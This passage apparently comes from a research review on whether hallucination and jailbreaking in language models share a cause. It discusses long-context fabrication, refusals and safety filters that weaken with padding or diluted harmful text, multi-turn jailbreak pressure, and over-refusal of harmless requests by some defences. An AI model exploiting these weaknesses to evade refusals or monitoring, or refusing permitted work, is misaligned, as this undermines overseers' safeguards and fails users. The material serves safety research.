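The scoring rules could widen the gap between the two results. Roig counted every wrong response to a probe as a fabrication, possibly including abstentions that the program failed to recognise. Eliav counted any failure to answer as correct, so a model that had stopped answering altogether would have received a perfect score.

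This second possibility is worth considering because the models Eliav tested did abstain more in long texts. They did so on a different set of questions, which stated a false value and asked whether it was right. The text contained the true value, so abstaining was a mistake. Claude Haiku never abstained at 2,000 tokens but did so 90 percent of the time at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 15 percent at 2,000 to 79 percent at 512,000. Gemini's rate was highest at 256,000, at 35 percent. The models agreed with the false value in at most 8.3 percent of answers for any combination of model, length and format.

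Excessive abstention does not fully explain why the models did not fabricate. In the shortest texts, several models almost never abstained on false-premise questions, yet they did not fabricate. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku correctly answered 82 to 87 percent of ordinary questions in three of the four text formats, so it had not stopped answering. In the longest texts, though, Eliav's scoring does not distinguish a model that has checked the text from one that has given up.

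Eliav suggests that developers may have trained newer models to abstain by penalising confident errors, and proposes comparing base models with their post-trained versions to test this. Researchers would also need to give the same models both sets of questions under the same instructions to resolve the conflict with Roig. The two studies are compatible if length increases fabrication mainly when a model is prone to guess and the text contains plausible wrong answers. The Balzac test fits this view. Without the added instruction, all four models fabricated at least 13 percent of the time on average across all lengths, and their rates at the maximum length were only 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points higher.

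### Errors in long answers

A long answer can contain more errors because it makes more claims. If each claim independently has a 2 percent chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has an 18 percent chance of including a false one. With 100 claims, the chance is 87 percent, even though each claim is just as likely to be true. A fair comparison between short and long answers should therefore use the share of claims that are false, as in Becker and colleagues' study of biographies, rather than the share of answers that contain an error. Even that share could rise without length itself causing fabrication, since a longer biography usually has to include more obscure facts.

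An early error might also cause later ones, since models tend to continue an answer in the way they began it. A model that states the wrong country of birth for a scientist may then name a school in that country. To test this, researchers would need to give a model two versions of the same unfinished answer, one with a true statement and one with a false one, and compare the claims that follow. The experiments with harmful openings used a similar method, but they measured compliance, not factual accuracy.

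Roig's data provide some indirect evidence that a model's own output can cause it to go wrong. Some models given long texts got stuck in loops, repeating themselves until they reached the maximum answer length. With 128,000-token texts, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14 percent of its answers at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, but only 2 percent at a temperature of one. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from how the software chose each token. Roig's explanation is that repetition makes further repetition more likely, and some randomness lets the model escape. In the earlier study, loops occurred mainly when a question required the model to combine facts from many documents. For one small Qwen3 model, the loop rate on such questions rose from 0.3 percent at 32,000 tokens to 37 percent at 200,000. These results do not show that one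 factual error leads to another, because a loop is not a false claim.

A second model could check a long answer against its source, but checking can also become harder as the source grows. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell faithful summaries of novels from ones with errors, where guessing would score 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 75.5 percent with 16,000 tokens of source text to 67 percent with 100,000, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's rose from 78.5 to 83 percent. The longest test had only 100 summaries, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

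## Why do refusals become unreliable in long texts?

A model may refuse more or less often in a long text than in a short one. In August 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", where parts of the safety training may degrade. The company described its planned improvements in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In 2026, OpenAI reported tests of "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over many messages.

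Researchers have suggested several causes. Most safety examples are short, so refusal may not carry over to long inputs, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. The model may attend less to a written safety instruction as more text follows it. A long prompt may contain patterns of compliance that the model imitates. Length may also disrupt a model's behaviour regardless of what the text contains.

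### Four agents, four patterns

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested four AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They took 44 harmful tasks, on subjects such as fraud and disinformation, from AgentHarm, a benchmark that simulates the tools. They also tested harmless tasks. To limit the effect of difficulty, they used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions. In the main test, they added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description.

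| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's 128,000-token limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Not tested beyond 10,000 tokens |

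Hadeliya and colleagues report in their abstract that Grok's refusal rate was about 10 percent with 200,000 tokens of padding, but their results section describes a fall by half, which would leave about 40 percent. Fewer refusals did not mean more harm in either case, because Grok's performance on harmful tasks also collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. In the longest texts, it often neither refused nor did what the user asked. The change in DeepSeek was small but more worrying. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less and completed more of the harmful work.

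Padding also affected when the agents refused. Most refusals came immediately, but in longer texts a larger share came after the agent had used at least one tool, especially with Grok. An agent that refuses at that point may already have gathered information for a harmful task.

These results come from only a few tasks and models, and random tokens are unlike anything an agent normally reads. GPT-4.1-nano performed better with padding from novels or encyclopedia articles. The services that ran the models may also have applied their own filters. Still, the opposite changes in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok are hard to explain if length steadily weakens refusal in all models.

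### When a refusal may be confusion

GPT-4.1-nano's rising refusal rate may not reflect growing caution, because its performance on harmless tasks halved over the same range. A model that loses track of its task may reply that it cannot help, and an automatic judge may count that reply as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. However, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, even though its performance had fallen further.

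Comparing how often a model refuses harmful and harmless tasks at each length would help to show whether its refusals reflect caution or confusion. If padding raised both refusal rates by 35 percentage points, for example, the model would have become less useful without getting any better at recognising harm.

Confusion can also lower the number of harmful answers without any refusal. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened the harmful text in a prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same, and most models then gave slightly fewer harmful answers. When the researchers read the answers, they found no refusals, but some models had responded with confusion, for instance by asking the user to stop repeating the text.

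Abstention and refusal are also related inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that call for abstention or refusal with closely matched prompts that a model should answer. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. Confusion in a long text might therefore activate some of the same patterns as a harmful request, but the study did not test long texts.

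### Keeping the length fixed

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used real documents instead of random tokens. It paired web pages on sensitive or dangerous subjects with requests likely to produce unsafe answers, creating 1,543 cases averaging about 5,400 words each. Of the 16 models tested, only two versions of Claude 3.5 answered safely in more than 55 percent of cases. All 16 answered safely more often when they received the request without the document.

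The scoring exaggerates this difference. A model tested with a document had to answer safely twice, once with the request before the document and once with it after, while a model tested without one had to answer safely only once. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.2 percent without documents. If the documents had no effect and the two answers were independent, it would answer safely both times in 0.742², or 55 percent, of cases. Its actual score was 13.4 percent, so the documents clearly made it less safe. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same calculation gives 81 percent, close to its actual score of 77.7 percent, so most of its fall from 89.9 percent could come from the scoring.

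To separate content from length, Lu and colleagues tested four models on 400 requests, accompanied by random words, an unrelated document, or the original document, all of equal length. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects, but all four models were least safe with the original document, so its content must have caused the difference. A related document may make a harmful request look like ordinary editing or research, or it may supply material for the answer.

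Lu and colleagues also shortened 200 long documents to several lengths, keeping the paragraphs most relevant to the dangerous subject. Adding the first 500 words made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini much less safe, and adding more changed little. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The longer versions also contained more material on the subject, so this test does not isolate the effect of length. But the GPT-4o results suggest that a short, relevant passage can cause most of the loss of safety.

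### Changing only the length

The experiment with lengthened harmful text comes closer to isolating the effect of length, because the text's meaning barely changed. Length had little effect on most of the models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma, but Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave many more harmful answers near their maximum input length. Unfamiliar distances between tokens could explain this, as they may explain some failures to find facts, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

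More recent models also mostly avoid fulfilling openly harmful requests when the text is longer. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. On average, the models left 100 percent of plainly stated harmful requests unfulfilled without filler and 95 percent with 64,000 tokens of filler, although Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55 percent.

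Hadeliya and colleagues' random padding also lengthened the text without changing the task, and it had much larger effects. One likely reason is that their agents had to carry out several steps correctly, so the padding could disrupt the work as well as the decision to refuse. These tests suggest that length alone can change refusals, but that the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

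### Do models need longer safety examples?

If refusals fail because safety examples are short, training on longer ones should help. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LongSafety*, a separate project with the same name, using 17,000 safety examples averaging about 41,000 tokens. They also made a short version with the same questions and answers but without the long texts. They fine-tuned two models on each version, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary long-text training data, and did the same with two existing sets of short safety examples, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

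The table shows how often the models chose a safe response on a multiple-choice test with up to 32,000 tokens of text.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| New examples without long texts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| New examples with long texts | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Including the long texts improved the results by 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen. Because the questions and answers were the same, the gain is good evidence that the length of safety examples matters. But the short version alone produced more than 60 percent of the total improvement in both models and worked much better than the existing short datasets, so the kinds of request in the examples seem to matter more than their length.

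This comparison has some weaknesses. Huang and colleagues did not report results for a model trained only on the ordinary long-text data, so part of every improvement may come from that data. Half of the test's ten task types also appeared in the new training data. Choosing a safe option from a list is also a less realistic test of refusal than writing a free answer, though it is easier to score.

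### Written instructions lose their force

Developers often put safety rules in a hidden instruction at the start of a conversation. If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, an instruction of P tokens followed by t more would receive this share:

P / (P + t)

If attention were spread evenly across tokens, a 500-token instruction would get a third of it after another 1,000 tokens, but less than 1 percent after another 65,000. Real attention is uneven, so the decline may be slower. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models followed their initial instructions less closely after only a few rounds of dialogue.

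Xiang measured the decline by giving small models two different prompts followed by the same text, then comparing the models' internal activity. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, where t is the length of the shared text, so ten times as much text left 20 to 28 percent of the difference. Increasing a model's attention to an instruction made it follow the instruction more closely, but also made it more likely to repeat the instruction's wording. Xiang did not test refusals.

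Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested whether a written safety instruction still helps a model resist jailbreaks after a long text. They gave a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters the instruction, then up to 65,536 tokens of filler from a 1908 history of the horse, and finally a known jailbreak. Without filler, two versions of the instruction raised the share of jailbreaks that the model resisted by about 21 and 43 percentage points. This benefit shrank as the filler grew, until the model resisted fewer jailbreaks with an instruction than without one.

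Defences that acted on every token kept working at all the lengths tested. Some added a learned pattern to the model's internal activity, and others made small changes to its parameters. Neither kind requires the model to attend to a distant instruction, so their success supports the idea that written instructions fail because attention to them fades. However, Lowet and Kurzeja did not measure attention, and fading attention does not explain why an instruction would eventually make the model less safe than having none. Several of the more robust defences also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points.

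Fading instructions cannot explain every failure, because a trained model can refuse without a written instruction. Without any added defence, Lowet and Kurzeja's model resisted 44.8 percent of the jailbreaks with no filler, 52.5 percent with 8,192 tokens of filler and 35.9 percent with 65,536. Only the amount of filler changed, so length also affected the trained refusals, but not in a consistent direction. This test used one family of jailbreaks on one small model, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

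### Why safety filters miss harm in long texts

Developers train safety filters mostly on short passages. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 filters, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. They placed short safe or unsafe passages in neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of unsafe passages that the filters detected fell by 50 percentage points on average, and by 15 to 86 points for individual filters. Accuracy on safe passages fell by only about 1 point on average.

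Adding neutral text to a harmful passage makes the text longer and the passage a smaller part of it. To separate this dilution from length, Chen and colleagues filled other texts with repeated copies of the harmful passage. Length without dilution lowered detection from 85 to 68 percent, while length and dilution together lowered it from 76 to 25 percent. The experiment may understate the effect of length in ordinary documents, because the repeated copies give a filter many chances to detect the harm.

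In six filters that Chen and colleagues examined more closely, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its initial level as the amount of neutral text grew. When they hid everything except the harmful passage from the filters, detection rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead, detection fell to 24.0 percent, so shortening the text was not enough. Strengthening the attention operations that focused most on harmful passages improved detection by up to 6.4 points, while strengthening random ones did not help.

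These interventions show that diluted attention contributes to the failure and doesn't just correlate with errors, although restoring some attention recovered only a small part of the loss. A practical remedy is to check a long text in smaller pieces, which improved the six filters' average results by 22 percent across five benchmarks.

The results may not apply directly to an assistant's refusals. A filter must detect a harmful passage anywhere in a text, while an assistant usually has to judge the request it is answering. If a user asks for help with a crime after a long, harmless document, the assistant can refuse without searching the document for harm.

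### Learning from earlier parts of a conversation

Research from 2024 on many-shot jailbreaking, which Huang and colleagues cite, showed that a model can also learn from patterns in a long prompt to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. This effect depends on what the prompt contains, so random padding should not produce it. It may not explain Lu and colleagues' results either, since a web page about a crime does not necessarily show anyone complying with a harmful request.

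Long conversations offer more opportunities for such learning because the model's own answers become part of its input. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models with an automated user that kept pursuing a harmful goal. Nearly all answers were safe at first, but the share of safe answers began to fall after three or four turns and was only about 45 percent by the eleventh. Partial concessions stayed in the conversation and may have influenced later answers, much as a harmful opening influences the rest of a single answer.

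The user's messages also changed as the conversation went on. Many later ones looked harmless on their own but still pursued the original goal through indirect wording or follow-up questions. The researchers therefore do not attribute the decline to accumulated text alone. To isolate the effect of earlier concessions, they would need to make the same final request in two equally long conversations, one in which the model had made concessions and one in which it had refused.

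## Do hallucination and jailbreaking share a cause?

Hallucination and jailbreaking share a cause in a broad sense. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is true or safe, and post-training only partly corrects this. Many grading schemes reward guessing, and safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Long texts can make a model both invent more and refuse less reliably, which also suggests a common cause.

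The claim that the same process inside the network goes wrong in both hallucination and jailbreaking is stronger than the claim that both originate in training. One repair should reduce both failures if they share this mechanism, but developers will need a separate remedy for each if they share only an origin.

### Two losses with a similar form

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for a shared mechanism in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*. They model each failure as a change to the model's input that lowers a loss. The jailbreak loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of a chosen harmful answer y*:

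L_jailbreak = −ln P(y* | altered input)

The hallucination loss concerns attention. For each token i of the answer, A_it is the attention weight on a chosen target position t, and A_ij is the weight on another position j:

L_hallucination = Σ_i [−ln A_it + λ × Σ_(j≠t) ln A_ij]

The first term falls as attention moves towards the target, and the second, weighted by λ, falls as attention leaves the other positions.

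Jin and colleagues propose that these two losses approach the same value as attention concentrates on the target position and the output concentrates on the target answer. They also propose that the losses' gradients share a component, so a change to the input that lowers one loss tends to lower the other.

They tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models with about 7 billion parameters that accept images as well as text. Both losses fell over 80 steps of optimisation on 50 text-only commonsense questions. The cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed above 0.93, meaning the angle between them was less than 22 degrees. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so the similarity is not due to chance.

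### What the propositions establish

The hallucination loss does not depend on whether an answer is true. Suppose a lease states a tenant's rent and the target position is that figure. Lowering the loss then directs attention to the correct answer, which should make a false answer less likely. If the target is an irrelevant word, lowering the same loss may make a false answer more likely. Jin and colleagues tracked attention and output scores in the optimisation experiments, but did not report whether the answers became false.

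The first proposition follows largely from a property of logarithms. Any loss of the form −ln p approaches zero as p approaches one, including the loss for correctly naming Canberra as Australia's capital, so two such losses can converge without having anything else in common.

Even this convergence does not follow from the stated assumptions. They require the raw scores of all other tokens to become negligible compared with the target's score, but a token with a score of zero still has a nonzero probability. If the target token has a score of 10 and the other 31,999 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 have scores of zero, the target's probability is only 41 percent and its loss is 0.90, while the attention loss can go to zero. The proof assumes that the two losses are equal and derives the relation between attention and output scores that this would require, but it does not show that models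 satisfy that relation.

The propositions also require different values of λ, so no single version of the hallucination loss satisfies both. The first requires λ to approach zero, which removes the penalty on attention to other positions. The second requires λ to be much larger than one, so that this penalty dominates. With a large λ, the hallucination loss can fall without limit as the other weights approach zero, whereas the jailbreak loss cannot fall below zero.

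The two gradients share a component because both losses depend on attention. The gradient of the loss for a correct answer would share it too. Whether the full gradients point the same way depends on the coefficients that multiply this component. For the jailbreak loss, the coefficient is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative. For the hallucination loss with a large λ, it is positive for every position except the target. The proof contains no derivation of its claim that the two come to resemble each other.

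The measured similarity is better evidence than the proof, but it does not fit the second proposition closely. For MiniGPT-4, the similarity rose only from 0.934 at λ = 0.1 to 0.968 at λ = 100, so most of it was already present where the proposition does not apply. Jin and colleagues also report no control comparing the jailbreak gradient with the gradient for a correct answer to the same question. If those gradients were equally similar, the result would be a general property of these models, not a link between two failures.

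### Did the defences just make the models more cautious?

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a remedy for one failure helps with the other. They used two jailbreak defences, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static, and two hallucination remedies, OPERA and VCD. The table shows the success rate of one jailbreak attack and the share of correct answers on HallusionBench, which tests whether models misjudge images such as optical illusions.

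| Method | LLaVA-1.5, correct | MiniGPT-4, correct | LLaVA-1.5, attack success | MiniGPT-4, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 15.2% | 82.2% | 74.8% |
| Goal Prioritization | 32.4% | 30.4% | 36.4% | 28.6% |
| AdaShield-Static | 30.2% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 23.6% |
| OPERA | 42.8% | 41.2% | 34.8% | 27.4% |
| VCD | 35.6% | 33.2% | 30.6% | 25.2% |

Every method improved both results in both models. VCD, which was designed to reduce hallucination, protected MiniGPT-4 from the attack almost as well as the best jailbreak defence. A second hallucination benchmark and a second attack gave similar results.

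The two jailbreak defences may have improved correctness simply by prompting the model to reason more carefully. Both are written instructions. Goal Prioritization includes an instruction to write out thoughts before the final answer, with three worked examples, and AdaShield-Static includes an instruction to examine the image carefully. Either instruction could help a model judge an optical illusion even if hallucination and jailbreaking had nothing in common. Repeating the tests with the safety content removed from the instructions would show how much of the gain came from careful reasoning.

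Greater caution could explain much of the fall in attack success. If MiniGPT-4 had refused two-thirds of all requests at random, harmful or not, the success rate would have fallen from 74.8 to about 25 percent, close to the result with VCD. The paper does not report how often the defended models refused harmless requests, so its results cannot rule out this explanation.

Extra refusals cannot explain the higher scores on HallusionBench, because a refusal does not count as a correct answer. But a model that used to accept whatever trick questions implied might score higher by becoming more sceptical. The tests are therefore reasonable evidence that some remedies have useful side effects in two small, older models, but weak evidence that the proposed losses cause those effects.

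### Truthfulness at the expense of refusal

These findings inspired Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) to look for a similar link in text-only models. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, they report that making a model more truthful made it easier to jailbreak, which is nearly the opposite effect.

They first applied two published methods for increasing truthfulness to Llama 3 8B. Both made the model more accurate on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, but also made attacks succeed more often on two sets of harmful requests. They then found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with false answers and steered the model away from it with increasing strength.

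| Steering strength | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

If a single fault caused both failures, reducing one should have reduced the other, as it did in the image models. The direction may partly represent willingness to answer, so steering along it might produce more correct answers to questions the model would otherwise avoid, and more compliance with harmful requests. Strong steering can also disrupt refusals by pushing the model's activity far outside its normal range. A comparison with equally strong steering in random directions would separate these explanations, but the main results don't include one.

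Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads (the separate attention operations within each layer) that contribute to both false answers and refusals. They identified these heads by switching off one head at a time and measuring the change in the probabilities of right and wrong answers, and of refusals and harmful answers. Altering the top 20 overlapping heads increased attack success considerably, which confirms that they support refusal. The researchers did not report whether the same change made the model's factual answers more accurate.

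Another experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that developers can avoid the trade-off. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on harmless commonsense questions raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.77 to 9.23 percent, or to 2.88 percent with a method that changes fewer parameters. They then isolated the patterns associated with refusal in the overlapping heads and prevented fine-tuning from changing them. With this method, attack success was 0.58 percent, and one TruthfulQA score rose from 34.8 to 36.5. The method also used 200 harmful prompts, which may have contributed to these results. Still, the experiment suggests that the two behaviours can be separated even when they share the same heads.

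Hallucination and jailbreaking might overlap in how models decline to answer. Son and colleagues' classifier, trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones fairly well. A model could use some of the same activity to abstain and to refuse, even if different errors prevent each. An intervention that makes the model decline more often would then reduce both failures, and one that makes it answer more readily could increase both. Making it answer more readily could also raise accuracy if the model had been declining questions it could answer correctly, as may have happened here.

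### When a jailbroken answer is false

Jailbroken answers often contain falsehoods, but these are not necessarily further evidence of a common cause. In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators often counted answers as successful jailbreaks even when the instructions were wrong, the text was incoherent or the model had drifted off the subject. Some answers even argued against the harmful request, which means the model had not complied with it. The researchers call all of these hallucinations, but only the false instructions fit the definition used here.

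They asked experts to review 200 answers. The experts judged 90 of them, or 45 percent, to be harmful.

| Evaluator | Answers marked harmful | False alarms | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95 | 55 | 50 |
| HarmBench | 110 | 40 | 20 |
| BabyBLUE, the researchers' own | 79 | 11 | 22 |

HarmBench's evaluator overstated the success rate by 10 percentage points. The AdvBench method, which looks for typical refusal phrases, misjudged more than half of the individual answers, but its false alarms and misses largely cancelled out, so its overall rate of 47.5 percent was close to the experts' figure. BabyBLUE, which checks coherence, relevance and factual accuracy, had far fewer false alarms but understated the overall rate. Half of the reviewed answers came from the researchers' own dataset, which may have favoured BabyBLUE.

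Whether a false answer should count as a successful jailbreak depends on what the test is for. If a model confidently gives useless instructions for a crime, its refusal training has failed, but counting the answer as dangerous overstates what the attacker gained.

A jailbreak can itself cause a model to answer falsely. Because dangerous instructions are hard to check, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, for *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). They applied eight existing jailbreaks across five benchmarks and found that the answers that got past the refusals were consistently less accurate, by up to 92 percent. An altered prompt can prevent a refusal and also make the task harder to understand, so a false answer from a jailbroken model does not show that hallucination and jailbreaking share a mechanism.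 The tests used models from early 2025 or before, and the loss of accuracy may differ in current ones.

### Different triggers

A common objection to a shared cause is that hallucinations and jailbreaks begin differently. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a January 2026 survey by Chen, Li and colleagues, describes hallucinations as spontaneous errors that occur when a model receives unfamiliar or incomplete input. In a jailbreak, an attacker designs the input to obtain prohibited content.

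The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, uses a similar distinction. Testers give a system an ordinary harmful request, then an adversarially altered version, and measure how much the system's safety declines. An ordinary question about an obscure person can cause hallucination without any such alteration.

Distinguishing the two failures by user intent is useful for measurement, but it does not settle whether they share a mechanism, because an accident or an attack could trigger the same weakness. The triggers also overlap. A user can deliberately encourage fabrication by asking about an invented concept as if it were real, and Hadeliya and colleagues found that random padding could change refusals even though it was not designed as an attack.

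The survey is also inconsistent. Its section on the differences calls the two failures fundamentally different, but its background section describes jailbreaking as a "structural hallucination". It supports this description by citing a paper on the inevitability of hallucination as though that paper's conclusion were about jailbreaking. As the other proofs of inevitability show, a limit on factual accuracy does not automatically imply a limit on refusal.

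### How the two failures looked inside one model

Studies of a model's internal activity provide more direct evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined both hallucination and jailbreaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a partial substitute for the network from "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced an answer, then tested the explanation by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

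The model's default on questions of fact was to abstain. Features associated with being unable to answer became active whenever it was responding as an assistant, but features for familiar people and subjects could suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name and answered basketball, but it abstained when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Artificially activating the "known answer" features made it name a sport for Batkin too, sometimes chess.

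The same process could also go wrong without intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write. The error arose because the model recognised his name, which partly suppressed the features for abstention even though it could not recall any of his papers. Strongly suppressing the "known answer" features eventually made the model abstain.

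The jailbreak worked differently. The prompt disguised a request for weapon instructions, and the model wrote the weapon's name before it recognised that the user was asking how to make it. The model then began to comply. By the time it recognised the request, it was in the middle of a sentence, where the probability of switching to a refusal was only about 5 percent. It refused when it began the next sentence. Artificially activating a feature that represents requests to make such a weapon could make the model refuse immediately.

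Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the delay in refusing partly to features that promote grammatical, consistent text. This fits the finding that safety training has less influence once a harmful answer has begun.

In this model, recognition had opposite effects on the two safeguards. Abstention was on by default, and the hallucination occurred because recognition of a name wrongly switched it off. Refusal depended on recognition of harm, which came too late to stop the jailbreak at first. A general increase in recognition would therefore not fix both errors.

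The processes still developed in similar ways during training. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning connects these concepts to refusal. They found few refusal features when they searched using only pretraining text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for abstention in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They repeated the main analysis on Llama 3.1 8B.

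Ferrando and colleagues looked for patterns in base models that distinguished people, films, cities and songs familiar to the models from unfamiliar ones. Although the patterns came from base models, strengthening the one for unfamiliar names made the smaller Gemma assistant abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects in each category. Removing that pattern from the model's parameters sharply reduced abstention. Effects in the larger Gemma model and Llama were similar but weaker. The researchers also compared these results with steering along random patterns, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation. Post-training seems to have linked abstention to a distinction the base models already made between familiar and unfamiliar names, much as it may link refusal to an existing recognition of harm.

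These studies support a shared origin better than a shared mechanism, but they do not rule out a shared mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues studied one jailbreak and a few chosen questions, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some interventions had to be very strong to change an answer. The method also does not explain what determines where the model attends, which seemed important in the jailbreak. It could therefore have missed a shared fault in attention, such as the one Jin and colleagues propose.

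A stronger test would change one process suspected of causing both problems, such as the pattern for unfamiliar names, and count how often the model gives false answers, declines questions it could answer, complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. If the change fixed a shared cause, all four counts would fall. If false answers and harmful compliance fell but the model declined more answerable questions and harmless requests, the change would only have made it more cautious.
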